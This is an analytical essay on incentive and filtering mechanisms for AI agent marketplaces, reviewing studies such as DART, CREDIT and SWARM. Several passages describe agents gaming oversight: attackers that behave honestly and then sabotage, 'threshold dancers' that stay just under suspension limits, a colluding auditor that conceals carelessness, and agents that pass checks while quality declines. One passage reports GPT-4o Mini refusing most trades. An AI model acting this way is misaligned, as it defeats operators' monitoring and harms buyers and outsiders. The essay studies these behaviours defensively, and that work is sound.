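| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, the planner could leave once the agents were cooperating, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it had to stay, but the rewards and penalties it gave shrank toward zero. It began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection was rare. Redistributing rewards between the agents worked less well in Stag Hunt because the planner couldn't make mutual defection worse for both agents at once.

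These results relied on exact knowledge of the agents' expected payoffs. When the planner had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61%, and the planner's average payments more than quadrupled.

Agents can also learn to pay each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another pays 1 to pull a lever. Ordinary learners never earned a positive reward. Simply letting them send payments makes learning difficult, because a payment may change the recipient's behavior only many episodes later. The paper's agents instead learned which payments to make by tracking how each payment changed the recipient's next learning update and whether that change benefited the payer. They consistently reached the best outcome.

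According to *D3C* (2020), this method is hard to use in large groups because every agent needs access to the others' decision rules. *D3C* also reports that ordinary learners did well in the simplified version of Clean Up that Yang and colleagues used, so success there is weak evidence that the payments helped. Yang and colleagues also built a version in which agents estimate one another's decision rules from their behavior. Competing companies would be more likely to accept that than to give rivals access to their agents' decision rules.

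### Credit for each agent's contribution

When a team shares one reward, an agent can't easily learn which of its actions helped. A designer can instead reward each agent for its marginal contribution, which is the difference between the team's result and the result if that agent had acted differently.

These contributions don't always add up to the team's output. If a project earns 24 only when all four agents work carefully, each agent's contribution is 24, and the four contributions total 96. A marketplace would need outside money to pay that much, but a developer can award the points in training.

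In Malenfant's experiments, an automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the overall score in the hazard game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that looked for hazards fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the training scenarios, the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions told agents to avoid it without checking.

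Malenfant then developed CREDIT, a method that creates four versions of each scenario. The versions look identical but contain different hidden hazards, and CREDIT replays each one with and without the agent looking. Looking earns credit only if it improves the result in every version after its downsides are subtracted.

| Muse Spark team success | Original scenarios | Danger unrelated to attractiveness | Least attractive option dangerous |
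|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 22% | 89% | 100% |
| Optimized for overall score | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CREDIT changes both the training scenarios and the way agents earn credit, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B agents trained with CREDIT looked 99% of the time, but their teams succeeded in only 42% of the original scenarios because they often failed to pass on or use what they found. The method also needs a simulator that can replay events, which a live marketplace doesn't have.

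### Promises that need not be paid

A trusted outsider can sometimes change behavior without paying anything. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example of the fast and slow servers, an outsider promises Agent 1 an extra 10 if both agents choose the fast server, and Agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2 fast | Agent 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

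Choosing the fast server is now the dominant strategy for Agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for Agent 2. They choose different servers, so the outsider owes nothing. This works only if the agents trust the promise and the outsider can see their choices.

Agents that explore or make mistakes will sometimes trigger the payments. If each agent picks the wrong server 5% of the time, the outsider pays 0.95 per round on average.

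Reward sharing can also stop the promise from working. If the two agents share 20% of their payoffs, Agent 2 gets 4.4 by choosing the slow server but 5 by joining Agent 1 on the fast one. Both then choose the fast server, and the outsider has to pay 10 every round.

### When sharing harms outsiders

Reward sharing gives agents a reason to care about the others in the pool, but not about anyone outside it. Suppose two competing sellers each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. These payoffs are the same as the coding agents', with a high price in place of careful work. Sharing 40% of profits therefore makes charging the high price a dominant strategy, so customers pay more even if the sellers never discuss prices.

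An incentive can be useful or harmful depending on who bears the cost. Willis and colleagues (2025) propose that fishing nations share profits to discourage overfishing. Smaller catches would protect fish stocks but could raise fish prices for consumers.

Reward sharing doesn't stop a deal that benefits everyone in the pool at others' expense. In the earlier example of a job with a 50% chance of being harmful, sharing between the buyer and seller leaves each with the same expected gain of 0.25, while outsiders still expect to lose 1. To prevent such deals, the designer would have to include outsiders' losses in the agents' payoffs, for instance by charging for external harm as Aiersilan and Savitt did.

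An auditor that shares rewards with the agents it audits has a reason to stay silent. In the inspection game, an auditor earned 4 for reporting a careless job, and the seller lost 10. If the two share a fraction s of their payoffs, the auditor gains 4(1 − s) by reporting and loses 10s. The auditor does better by staying silent once s exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. The 40% share that makes two coding agents careful would therefore make this auditor conceal carelessness. Doubling the seller's loss to 20 worsens the problem by lowering this threshold to about 17%.

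## Mechanisms that change which interactions occur

A marketplace can refuse a harmful job instead of changing what agents earn from it. It can also give the job to a different seller, or keep an unreliable seller out.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the mechanism decides | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | An estimate of how likely a job is to be beneficial | Whether the job goes ahead | It may lose this job but can propose others |
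| Partner choice | Other agents' records | Which agent to deal with | It gets more or fewer offers |
| Reputation-based routing | Each agent's skills, record and workload | Which agent gets a job | Its share of the work rises or falls |
| Entry stake | A deposit | Whether the agent may take part | It ties up money or stays out |
| Circuit breaker | The agent's recent record | Whether to suspend the agent | It gets no work for a while |
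| Permanent exclusion | Evidence of serious or repeated violations | Whether to remove the agent | It loses all future work |
| Rewiring | The recent behavior of current and possible partners | Which links to add or cut | Its set of partners changes |

An acceptance threshold is the simplest of these mechanisms. In the earlier example of jobs that can harm outsiders, a threshold of 0.6 blocks the jobs that would profit the buyer and seller but cause a loss overall. It works even if the agents ignore payoffs, but it depends on accurate estimates. If the platform overestimates every job's chance by 0.1, it will accept some jobs with a true chance of 0.5, which lose 0.5 each on average.

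An entry stake can screen agents by relying on what they know about themselves. Suppose a marketplace requires a stake of 30 and audits each seller once, and a seller forfeits its stake if the audit reports it as careless. The audit catches 80% of careless sellers and wrongly reports 5% of careful ones. A seller that can produce only careless code expects to lose 24, while a careful one expects to lose 1.5. If each would otherwise earn 20, the careless seller stays out and the careful one joins, without the marketplace having to identify either. But a careful seller that can't raise 30 also stays out.

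### The sorting condition

Partner choice, routing and rewiring can make careful work profitable by bringing careful agents together. To see how much sorting this takes, consider a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Let p be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q the chance that a defector's partner does. The average payoffs per interaction are:

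- cooperator: bp − c
- defector: bq

Cooperators earn more when bp − c is greater than bq, that is, when

p − q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's by more than one third. Random matching in a large group gives everyone the same chance, so defectors earn more however many cooperators there are.

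Cooperators can also earn more than defectors by having more partners. In *Cooperators Unite!*, a model of cooperation on networks, a cooperator with k links, i of them to other cooperators, earns bi − ck. With b = 100 and c = 50, if everyone had equally many partners, cooperators would earn more only if the fraction of their partners who cooperate exceeded the same fraction for defectors by more than 0.5. When the number of partners differs, a smaller gap can be enough. A cooperator with ten partners, seven of whom cooperate, earns 200, while a defector with four partners, one of whom cooperates, earns 100, although the gap is only 0.45.

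A platform that sorts agents by their records needs those records to be fairly accurate. The next table shows a case where half the agents cooperate, b = 3 and c = 1. The platform labels each agent reliable or unreliable and pairs it only with agents that have the same label.

| Correct labels | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Gap | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
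|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

If a is the share of correct labels, the gap is (2a − 1)², so about 79% of the labels must be right. Sorting is harder when cooperators are rare. If only 10% of agents cooperate, labels that are 80% accurate produce a gap of 0.17, because most of the agents labeled "reliable" are defectors. Matching by record is therefore better at protecting existing cooperation than at starting it.

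### When only one side chooses

Free choice of partners doesn't automatically give cooperators better partners than defectors, since defectors also gain from choosing cooperative partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained small learning programs to maximize only their own payoffs. In each round, every agent saw the others' most recent moves and picked a partner, which couldn't refuse, for one game of Prisoner's Dilemma.

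With random matching, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose partners, they also defected at first. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had learned to find cooperators and exploit them, so choice initially helped defectors. But cooperators attracted more games, which gave them more chances to earn rewards, and agents began to learn tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move. Exploitation fell sharply after about 5,000 episodes. By 10,000, about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and by 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation.

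This outcome depended on how often the agents experimented with random moves. When they experimented too little, they did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. When they experimented more, they went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end.

The records could also mislead agents, because an agent that defected to punish a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round, so others chose it less often. At one stage, the agents that earned the most cooperated with everyone and left punishment to others. A longer record that included each partner's moves could help agents tell punishment from exploitation.

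### Changeable networks in human experiments

The best-known human evidence comes from *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design in detail. Groups of about 20 people started with a fifth of all possible links in place. In each round, a player made one choice that applied to all their neighbors. They either paid 50 points per neighbor to give each neighbor 100, or gave nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

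In some groups, the researchers then picked 10% or 30% of all pairs at random. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could make or break a link between them. Cooperation held steady when 30% of pairs could change. It declined when only 10% could, when the network was fixed, and when the researchers reshuffled it at random every round.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) used the same payoffs with 1,529 people in 90 networks and found the most cooperation when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links rarely changed, people kept many of them, including links to defectors. When links changed very often, defectors formed links to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them, and cooperators responded by defecting.

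Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found no such decline when players could change links often. Their groups of 24 people played for 12 rounds. Players could choose whom to approach, a new link needed both players' consent, and either could end it. When players could change links at least every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. Allowing more frequent changes brought smaller and smaller gains in cooperation but did not reduce it. The consent requirement may explain the difference, because a defector couldn't reconnect with a cooperator who refused.

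Even so, cooperators in this experiment rarely cut links with defectors, and they accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals when they could change links every round. The researchers suspected that the payoffs caused this, so they changed them in further games.

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator meets defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 7 | 7 |
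| Defector meets defector | 1 | −1 |
| Share of link changes that cut a link | 10% | 22% |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator saved 1 point by dropping a defector and gained 4 by linking to another cooperator, so a player who could make only a few changes did better by adding links. Under the modified payoffs, dropping a defector saved 5 points. Cooperation lasted longer with these payoffs, and it was above 90% for nine of the 12 rounds in seven of the nine trials.

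For the same reason, a code marketplace can't rely on buyers to drop a careless seller. If cardholders bear the losses from a payment script that leaks card data, the buyer loses little by keeping the seller.

Freedom to move isn't enough to increase cooperation if people can't choose their partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid while playing with whoever was nearby, and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as cooperators at the edges grew tired of being cheated.

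### Language-model agents that choose partners

The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight agents running on small open models play a similar game for 16 rounds, with chances to add or drop links after each round. When all eight used the same model, Mistral agents always cooperated, Gemma 3 agents cooperated between 19% and 76% of the time depending on the starting network, and Phi-3 agents cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time.

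The experiment had no fixed network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether rewiring helped. In at least one setting, rewiring can't have sorted the agents much. Mixed groups that started in a tightly clustered network averaged 6.25 links per agent out of a possible seven, and this rose to 6.5. The Phi-3 agents in these groups cooperated only 28% of the time, yet almost all agents remained linked to almost all the others.

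*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a reputation system called RepuNet. In RepuNet, agents describe each other's reputations in words and give a score from −1 to 1. They also gossip about agents they are pleased or unhappy with, then decide which links to keep. The system sustained cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game, where it otherwise collapsed. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off exploitative ones. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation, so choosing partners was only part of the cause.

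Reputation records don't always have the intended effect on language models. In *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, reputation was significantly less effective than repeated play. Simple records worked slightly better than more detailed ones. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. If agents respond to records this way, a platform may do better to use the records itself rather than rely on the agents to do so.

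### Routing jobs by reputation

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, describe a system that does this. DART splits a project into tasks and gives each candidate agent a score:

w₁M + w₂rM − w₃L.

M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, r is its reputation and L is its workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. DART then picks an agent at random, with each agent's chance proportional to e raised to its score. After the task, it moves the agent's reputation toward its latest performance and subtracts penalties for past failures and recent suspicious behavior. New agents start with a reputation of 0.50.

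Reputation has a fairly small effect in this formula. If two idle agents both match a task at 0.9, but one has a reputation of 0.8 and the other 0, their scores differ by 0.24 under equal weights. The one with the higher reputation is therefore only about 27% more likely to get the task.

The test results fit this. With 19 agents and 150 tasks, choosing agents by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 90.4%. The rates varied by about two points across the five runs, so this gain could be due to chance. The full system, which also used workload, incentives and detection of suspicious behavior, reached 93.3%.

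DART permanently removes an agent when its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines failure, poor quality, failed verification, poor skill match and lateness. To test DART against attackers, the researchers added three agents that worked honestly for 29 rounds and then began to spoil their output.

| Share of tasks the attacker spoiled | Rounds until removal |
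|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 60% | 20 |

DART removed no honest agents in this test. Task success was 100% before the attack, fell to 87.6% during it and recovered to 99.8%. The recovery came from removing attackers rather than from routing tasks away from them. The attackers received 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds, slightly more than the 11% or so they would have received if tasks had been assigned at random among the agents still in the pool.

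### Setting thresholds for suspension and exclusion

DART judges agents on their last few tasks so that an agent can't use a long honest record to hide a sudden change in behavior. A longer window gives steadier estimates but slows detection. In further simulations, Kumal and colleagues found that the average delay before detection rose from 6.1 rounds with a window of three tasks to 48 rounds with a window of 20.

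The threshold involves a similar trade-off. Lowering it to 0.35 cut the delay to 7.3 rounds, but DART then wrongly removed 13.2% of honest agents. Thresholds of 0.55 or more avoided wrongful removals but had delays of up to 15.7 rounds.

An attacker that knows DART's 0.65 threshold can stay below it. Under DART's formula, a late and completely failed task scores about 0.91 for an agent with the right skills, and a good task scores about 0.03. An agent that spoiled exactly three of every five tasks would average 0.56 and never reach the threshold. Its reputation would suffer, but it would still get work. The attacker that spoiled 60% of its tasks was presumably caught because it sometimes spoiled several in a row. Kumal and colleagues did not test attackers that adapt to the threshold.

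When a circuit breaker suspends agents only temporarily, wrongful suspensions do less harm, so its threshold can be stricter. Suppose a code marketplace suspends any seller with at least three bad reports in a batch of ten audits. The audits catch 80% of careless jobs and wrongly report 5% of careful ones.

| Share of jobs done carelessly | Chance of suspension per ten audits |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
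| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 87% |
| All | Over 99.9% |

Over ten such batches, about 11% of fully careful sellers would trigger the breaker at least once. That may be tolerable if they miss a week's work, but less so if they are permanently excluded.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an agent economy that automatically freezes suspicious work. People set the minimum stakes and the thresholds that trigger a freeze. Agents can decide what work to do, but they can't change the rules used to judge them.

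Any rule based on failures also has to allow for task difficulty. The DART agents that answered questions from structured databases of facts temporarily lost reputation, which Kumal and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in those tasks. If a marketplace ignored such differences, careful sellers would learn to avoid hard jobs.

### Newcomers and concentration

A minimum reputation can shut out newcomers completely. If sellers need a score of 0.6 to get work and start at 0.5, a new seller can never do the job that would raise its score. RepuNet has a milder form of this problem, because an agent can hear good gossip about a stranger but can't link to the stranger until the two have met. DART avoids a complete lockout because every agent it hasn't removed keeps some chance of being picked.

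Checking strangers more thoroughly has drawbacks. *Know Thy Neighbor*, a study of networks that can change, reports that costly information can hurt cooperation. A marketplace could instead reserve small jobs for newcomers, which limits the damage a bad one can do. If new accounts are free, however, a cheat can keep opening them to get more of those jobs.

Reputation can also concentrate work on a few agents. If one of two equally good sellers happens to fail its first job, and the marketplace always picks the seller with the better record, the one that failed may never get a second job to repair its record. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, a few cooperative agents initially received most of the selections, but selections spread out as more agents learned tit-for-tat. Concentration also makes a later failure more serious, because more work depends on the same agent. DART's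 workload term and random choice both counteract concentration, but they sometimes pass over the best agent for a task.

### Adverse selection

All these mechanisms assume that the system can tell good agents from bad ones at least slightly better than chance. When buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, the good sellers may leave the market. George Akerlof described this process in a 1970 paper on used cars, where sellers know more about a car's condition than buyers do.

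Suppose careful work in a code marketplace costs the seller 6 and is worth 10 to a buyer, while careless work costs 2 and is worth 3. Buyers can't tell careful work from careless work, and they compete until they pay the average value. If half the sellers are careful, the price is 6.5 and both kinds of seller can trade. If the careful share drops below 43%, the price falls below 6 and careful sellers quit. Buyers soon realize that only careless work is left and pay 3. Each lost sale of careful work would have created a surplus of 4.

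A bad filter can drive careful sellers out of a working market. Suppose the marketplace introduces an entry test that careful sellers pass 60% of the time, while careless sellers, who have tuned themselves to the test, pass 90% of the time. Half of the applicants are still careful, but only 40% of those admitted are. The price drops to 5.8 and the careful sellers leave, so the marketplace would have done better without the test.

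The pass rate alone wouldn't reveal this problem. To find it, the marketplace could admit a small random sample of the sellers that failed, audit their work closely and compare it with the work of those that passed.

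## Redistributing payoffs compared with changing interactions

A marketplace that wants less harmful code can charge sellers for the harm they cause, or it can refuse some of the jobs. To compare the two, group interactions into types by how harmful they are. If type k occurs nₖ times and causes average harm hₖ, then

total harm = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃ + …

Payments between agents don't appear in this sum. A payment made after a harmful job reduces harm only if it leads agents to work differently or leave. A filter reduces the number of harmful jobs even if agents ignore payoffs.

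### An example with 100 jobs

Suppose a code marketplace handles 100 jobs. Eighty are good, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, and 20 are bad, each with a 90% chance. On average, 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 26 jobs cause harm, or 0.26 per job.

The table compares several responses. The last column uses the payoffs from the earlier example, in which a beneficial job is worth 2 to the buyer and seller together, while a harmful one costs them 1 and outsiders 2. It assumes that any money the agents pay goes to someone.

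| Response | Jobs done | Harmful jobs | Harm per job | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 70 |
| Charge that agents ignore | 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 70 |
| Charge that turns half the bad jobs into good ones | 100 | 18 | 0.18 | 110 |
| Charge that drives away half the bad jobs | 90 | 17 | 0.19 | 95 |
| Filter that rejects 75% of bad jobs and 10% of good ones | 77 | 11.7 | 0.15 | 95.5 |

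The filter prevents the most harm, but it loses 23 jobs, eight of them good. Because a reformed job creates value and a rejected one doesn't, a charge would match the filter on total value if it reformed 32% of the bad jobs. It would have to reform 89% of them to match the filter on the number of harmful jobs.

Harm per job can be misleading when the number of jobs changes. If a flat fee drives away 20 good jobs and no bad ones, the number of harmful jobs falls from 26 to 24, but harm per job rises from 0.26 to 0.30.

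### The SWARM simulations

Aiersilan and Savitt compared both kinds of mechanism in SWARM, a simulation framework they built. Five to ten scripted agents interact over 20 periods of 15 steps each. Honest agents try to complete tasks well, opportunistic ones chase short-term payoffs, deceptive ones inflate their scores without doing useful work, and adversarial ones try to cause harm.

The system can't observe directly whether an interaction is beneficial, so it estimates this from four signals. Task progress has a weight of 0.4. The amount of rework, problems such as rejections by a checker, and the change in the partner's engagement each have a weight of 0.2. Together they give a score v between −1 and 1, and the estimated chance that the interaction is beneficial is

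p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

For example, a job with task progress of 0.8, no other problems and no change in engagement scores 0.72, so p is 0.81. If the seller has to redo the work once, p falls to 0.71. Aiersilan and Savitt did not calibrate these estimates against human judgments. The formula also can't give a value below 0.12, yet the paper's appendix lists an average of 0.098 for adversarial agents.

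Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, so it measures harm per interaction rather than total harm.

Let S be the surplus that the two agents expect to create, and E the harm that outsiders can expect. The agents' payoffs are:

- initiator: θS − t − c₁ − ρ₁E + wr₁
- partner: (1 − θ)S + t − c₂ − ρ₂E + wr₂

Here θ is the initiator's share of the surplus, which is one half in every scenario, and t is a payment from the initiator to the partner. The costs c₁ and c₂ include taxes, audit penalties and lost stakes. The last term is a reward for reputation. Each agent also pays a fraction ρ of the external harm.

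### The charge for harm

Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ for both agents from 0 to 1, running each setting with the same five random seeds.

| Share of harm charged to each agent (ρ) | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.315 | −67.5 |

Toxicity is the same to four decimal places in every row, while welfare falls linearly, by about 33 for each 0.1 increase in ρ. This would happen if the agents had exactly the same interactions each time but more was deducted from their payoffs as ρ rose.

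Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that charging agents for all the harm makes the system unsustainable at this level of harm. But the payoff equations charge each agent ρE, so when ρ is 1 they charge the pair twice for the same harm. The reported totals fit this reading. At a toxicity of 0.315, a pair's average surplus is 1.055 and the average external harm is 0.63. Charging both agents in full would take 1.19 times the surplus, and charging for the harm once would take 0.60 times. The reported fall in welfare is 1.26 times the starting value, which is much closer to the ratio for charging twice.

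The equations also don't assign the money to anyone, though a real platform could keep it or compensate outsiders. The next table adds the missing items, taking external harm as about 165, the amount implied by the fall in welfare.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' payoffs | 262.1 | 97.3 | −67.5 |
| Money collected in charges | 0 | 164.8 | 329.6 |
| Harm to outsiders | −164.8 | −164.8 | −164.8 |
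| Total | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

The total never changes. The starting figure of 262 leaves out the harm to outsiders, and the final figure of −67 subtracts it twice. The project's website, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, describes external harm as fully priced from ρ = 0.5, where the two agents together bear all of it. The site also reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, which it calls a measurement artifact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

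### Agents that can respond to a charge

The constant toxicity is weak evidence about the effect of charges in general, because these agents follow scripts. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that most of their agents treat taxes, suspensions and audits as accounting entries.

With the payoffs in the 100-job example, two agents that maximize their payoffs and together pay for external harm once would take a job only if p is above 0.6, the same as the earlier acceptance threshold. If both agents pay in full, their joint gain is 7p − 5, so they would take a job only if p is above 0.71. They would then turn down jobs with p between 0.6 and 0.71, which are worth doing even after subtracting the harm to outsiders. The average interaction in the SWARM sweep, with p at 0.685, falls in this range.

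A charge and a filter can stop the same jobs, but a filter needs a good estimate before the job starts. If the platform instead charges for harm that occurs, sellers can use what they know about their own work to decide which jobs to take. SWARM's charge doesn't have this advantage, because it is based on the system's estimate of p.

Baumann and colleagues showed in the Prisoner's Dilemma that payments can change how learning agents behave. In *LOPT* (2023), a central planner learns a tax or allowance for each agent so that the agent's reward reflects its effect on others. The paper reports better results than other methods in social dilemmas.

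### Taxes, audits and fading reputations

For the remaining tests, Aiersilan and Savitt started from a strict set of rules with a 10% transaction tax, a 25% audit probability, a circuit breaker and reputations that fade over time. They then varied one rule at a time in a group of three honest agents, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial.

| Rule | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
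| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
| Audit probability | 0% | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Share of reputation kept each period | 70% | 0.303 | 108.2 |
| | 100% | 0.292 | 117.7 |

The tax nearly halved welfare without reducing toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt call this a pure deadweight loss, which in economics means value that nobody receives, but a real platform would collect part of it as tax revenue. The tax also changed toxicity slightly, so it must have affected which interactions took place or how they went. In another SWARM experiment, a 15% tax reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, again with little effect on toxicity.

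Audits had almost no effect. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that a low audit rate may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties were too small. The first explanation doesn't fit, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. Larger penalties wouldn't deter these agents either, because the agents can't respond to penalties. The sweep therefore doesn't provide evidence against the deterrence condition, which applies to agents that compare payoffs.

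Letting reputations fade made both measures slightly worse, possibly because it erased useful information about which agents were honest. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that fading discourages cooperative agents, but scripted agents can't become discouraged. According to SWARM's package documentation, the fading rule erodes honest agents' standing as well as punishing bad ones.

### The circuit breaker

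An agent's recent toxicity or number of violations can trigger SWARM's circuit breaker, which suspends the agent for a fixed number of periods. This was the only mechanism in the strict rules that directly stopped an agent from interacting.

Aiersilan and Savitt's welfare figures appear to leave out the harm to outsiders, which makes loose thresholds look better. The last column roughly corrects for this by estimating the number of interactions (reported welfare divided by average surplus) and subtracting the harm they would cause from reported welfare. It ignores taxes and other costs.

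| Threshold | Toxicity | Reported welfare | Estimated value including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 | 21 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 | 26 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 | 26 |

A threshold of 0.35 gives the lowest toxicity, but reported welfare is highest at 0.65 and 0.80. Subtracting the harm to outsiders from welfare makes 0.35 the best on both measures, although the estimates are too rough to determine the exact threshold.

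The breaker's strictest setting is the worst, probably because it suspends honest agents. Under SWARM's default scoring, an honest agent has an average p of about 0.74 and therefore a toxicity of about 0.26, above the threshold of 0.20. The breaker would keep removing the agents whose work lowers average toxicity.

The paper's best-known result compares the strict rules with a market that has no rules. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules. However, the ungoverned market had only five agents, none of them adversarial. The strict market added one opportunistic and one adversarial agent and used different payoffs. The rules may have helped, since toxicity was no higher despite the worse population. Testing this would require running both sets of rules with the same agents and payoffs.

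### Agents that stay below the threshold

Aiersilan and Savitt also tested a market with two honest agents, three agents that interact only with reliable partners, and three "threshold dancers", which adjust their quality to stay just within the limit. This market had the highest welfare of any scenario, 354.8, but its toxicity rose to 0.353 and it failed the safety criteria in all five runs.

Welfare is high mostly because the measure leaves out outsiders. With the same rough correction as before, the total is about 89, only slightly above the ungoverned market's 82 despite having eight agents instead of five. It is also unclear how close the dancers came to suspension, because the paper's settings list a threshold of 0.80 but its discussion describes agents that stay just below 0.35.

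A breaker set at 0.35 treats a seller with a toxicity of 0.34 the same as one at 0.26, whereas a charge that rises with harm distinguishes between them. If each harmful job costs outsiders 2 and the seller pays for all of it, the first seller pays 0.68 per job and the second 0.52. A platform could use both mechanisms, charging for smaller harms and suspending agents that cause large ones.

Other agents in SWARM behaved well for a while after a suspension, then went back to causing harm. In a market with two of these agents, two ordinary adversarial agents and four honest ones, all interaction eventually stopped. Toxicity for the whole run was 0.308, close to the ungoverned market's 0.300, because periods with no interactions don't count toward the average. An operator who monitored only toxicity could miss that the market had shut down.

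Pass-or-fail tests have a similar weakness. In another experiment, an agent kept passing these tests while cutting its costs by 98% over 579 interactions. Measures that tracked gradual changes in quality detected the decline.

### Adaptive acceptance

Aiersilan and Savitt also tested the harm charge with an acceptance threshold that adjusts over time. With ρ at 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than under a fixed threshold. They report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection.

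This result supports combining the two kinds of mechanism, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A stricter threshold blocks bad jobs, while learning turns some of them into good ones. Testing the charge and the threshold separately, each with and without learning, would measure their contributions.

SWARM's experiments with language models mainly tested whether its scoring works on these models. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, proposed about eight times as many interactions as scripted agents but had nearly the same payoffs. GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, refused about 73 of 80 trades in a market with deceptive agents. Refusing this often limits the harm agents suffer, but it also makes them miss good trades.

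The scoring can also penalize caution. Agents instructed to prioritize safety scored slightly worse on toxicity because their wary language lowered their marks for cooperation. A filter based on these scores could therefore reject the agents it is meant to favor.

### When a fine drives agents out

A fine can change behavior, remove agents or do both, depending on its size and on what the agents can do. Suppose a seller earns 3 from a careless job and 1 from a careful one. Some sellers can choose how to work, while others can only produce careless code. Audits catch 80% of the careless jobs they check and wrongly report 5% of the careful ones, so a careful seller's expected fine is one sixteenth of a careless seller's.

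| Expected fine per careless job | Seller that can choose | Seller that can only be careless |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.1 | Works carelessly | Works carelessly |
| 2.1 to 3 | Works carefully | Works carelessly |
| 3 to 16 | Works carefully | Leaves |
| More than 16 | Leaves | Leaves |

A fine between 3 and 16 leads one kind of seller to improve its behavior and drives the other kind out of the market. Above 16, careful sellers leave as well because wrongful fines cost them more than they earn, so the fine has the same effect as closing the market, even though it doesn't directly block any jobs.

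These results assume that sellers leave when they expect to lose money. Scripted agents may keep working at a loss until they run out of funds, and some platforms will then remove them. Forfeiting a stake can also exclude an agent, as well as reduce its payoff, if the agent can't afford another stake.

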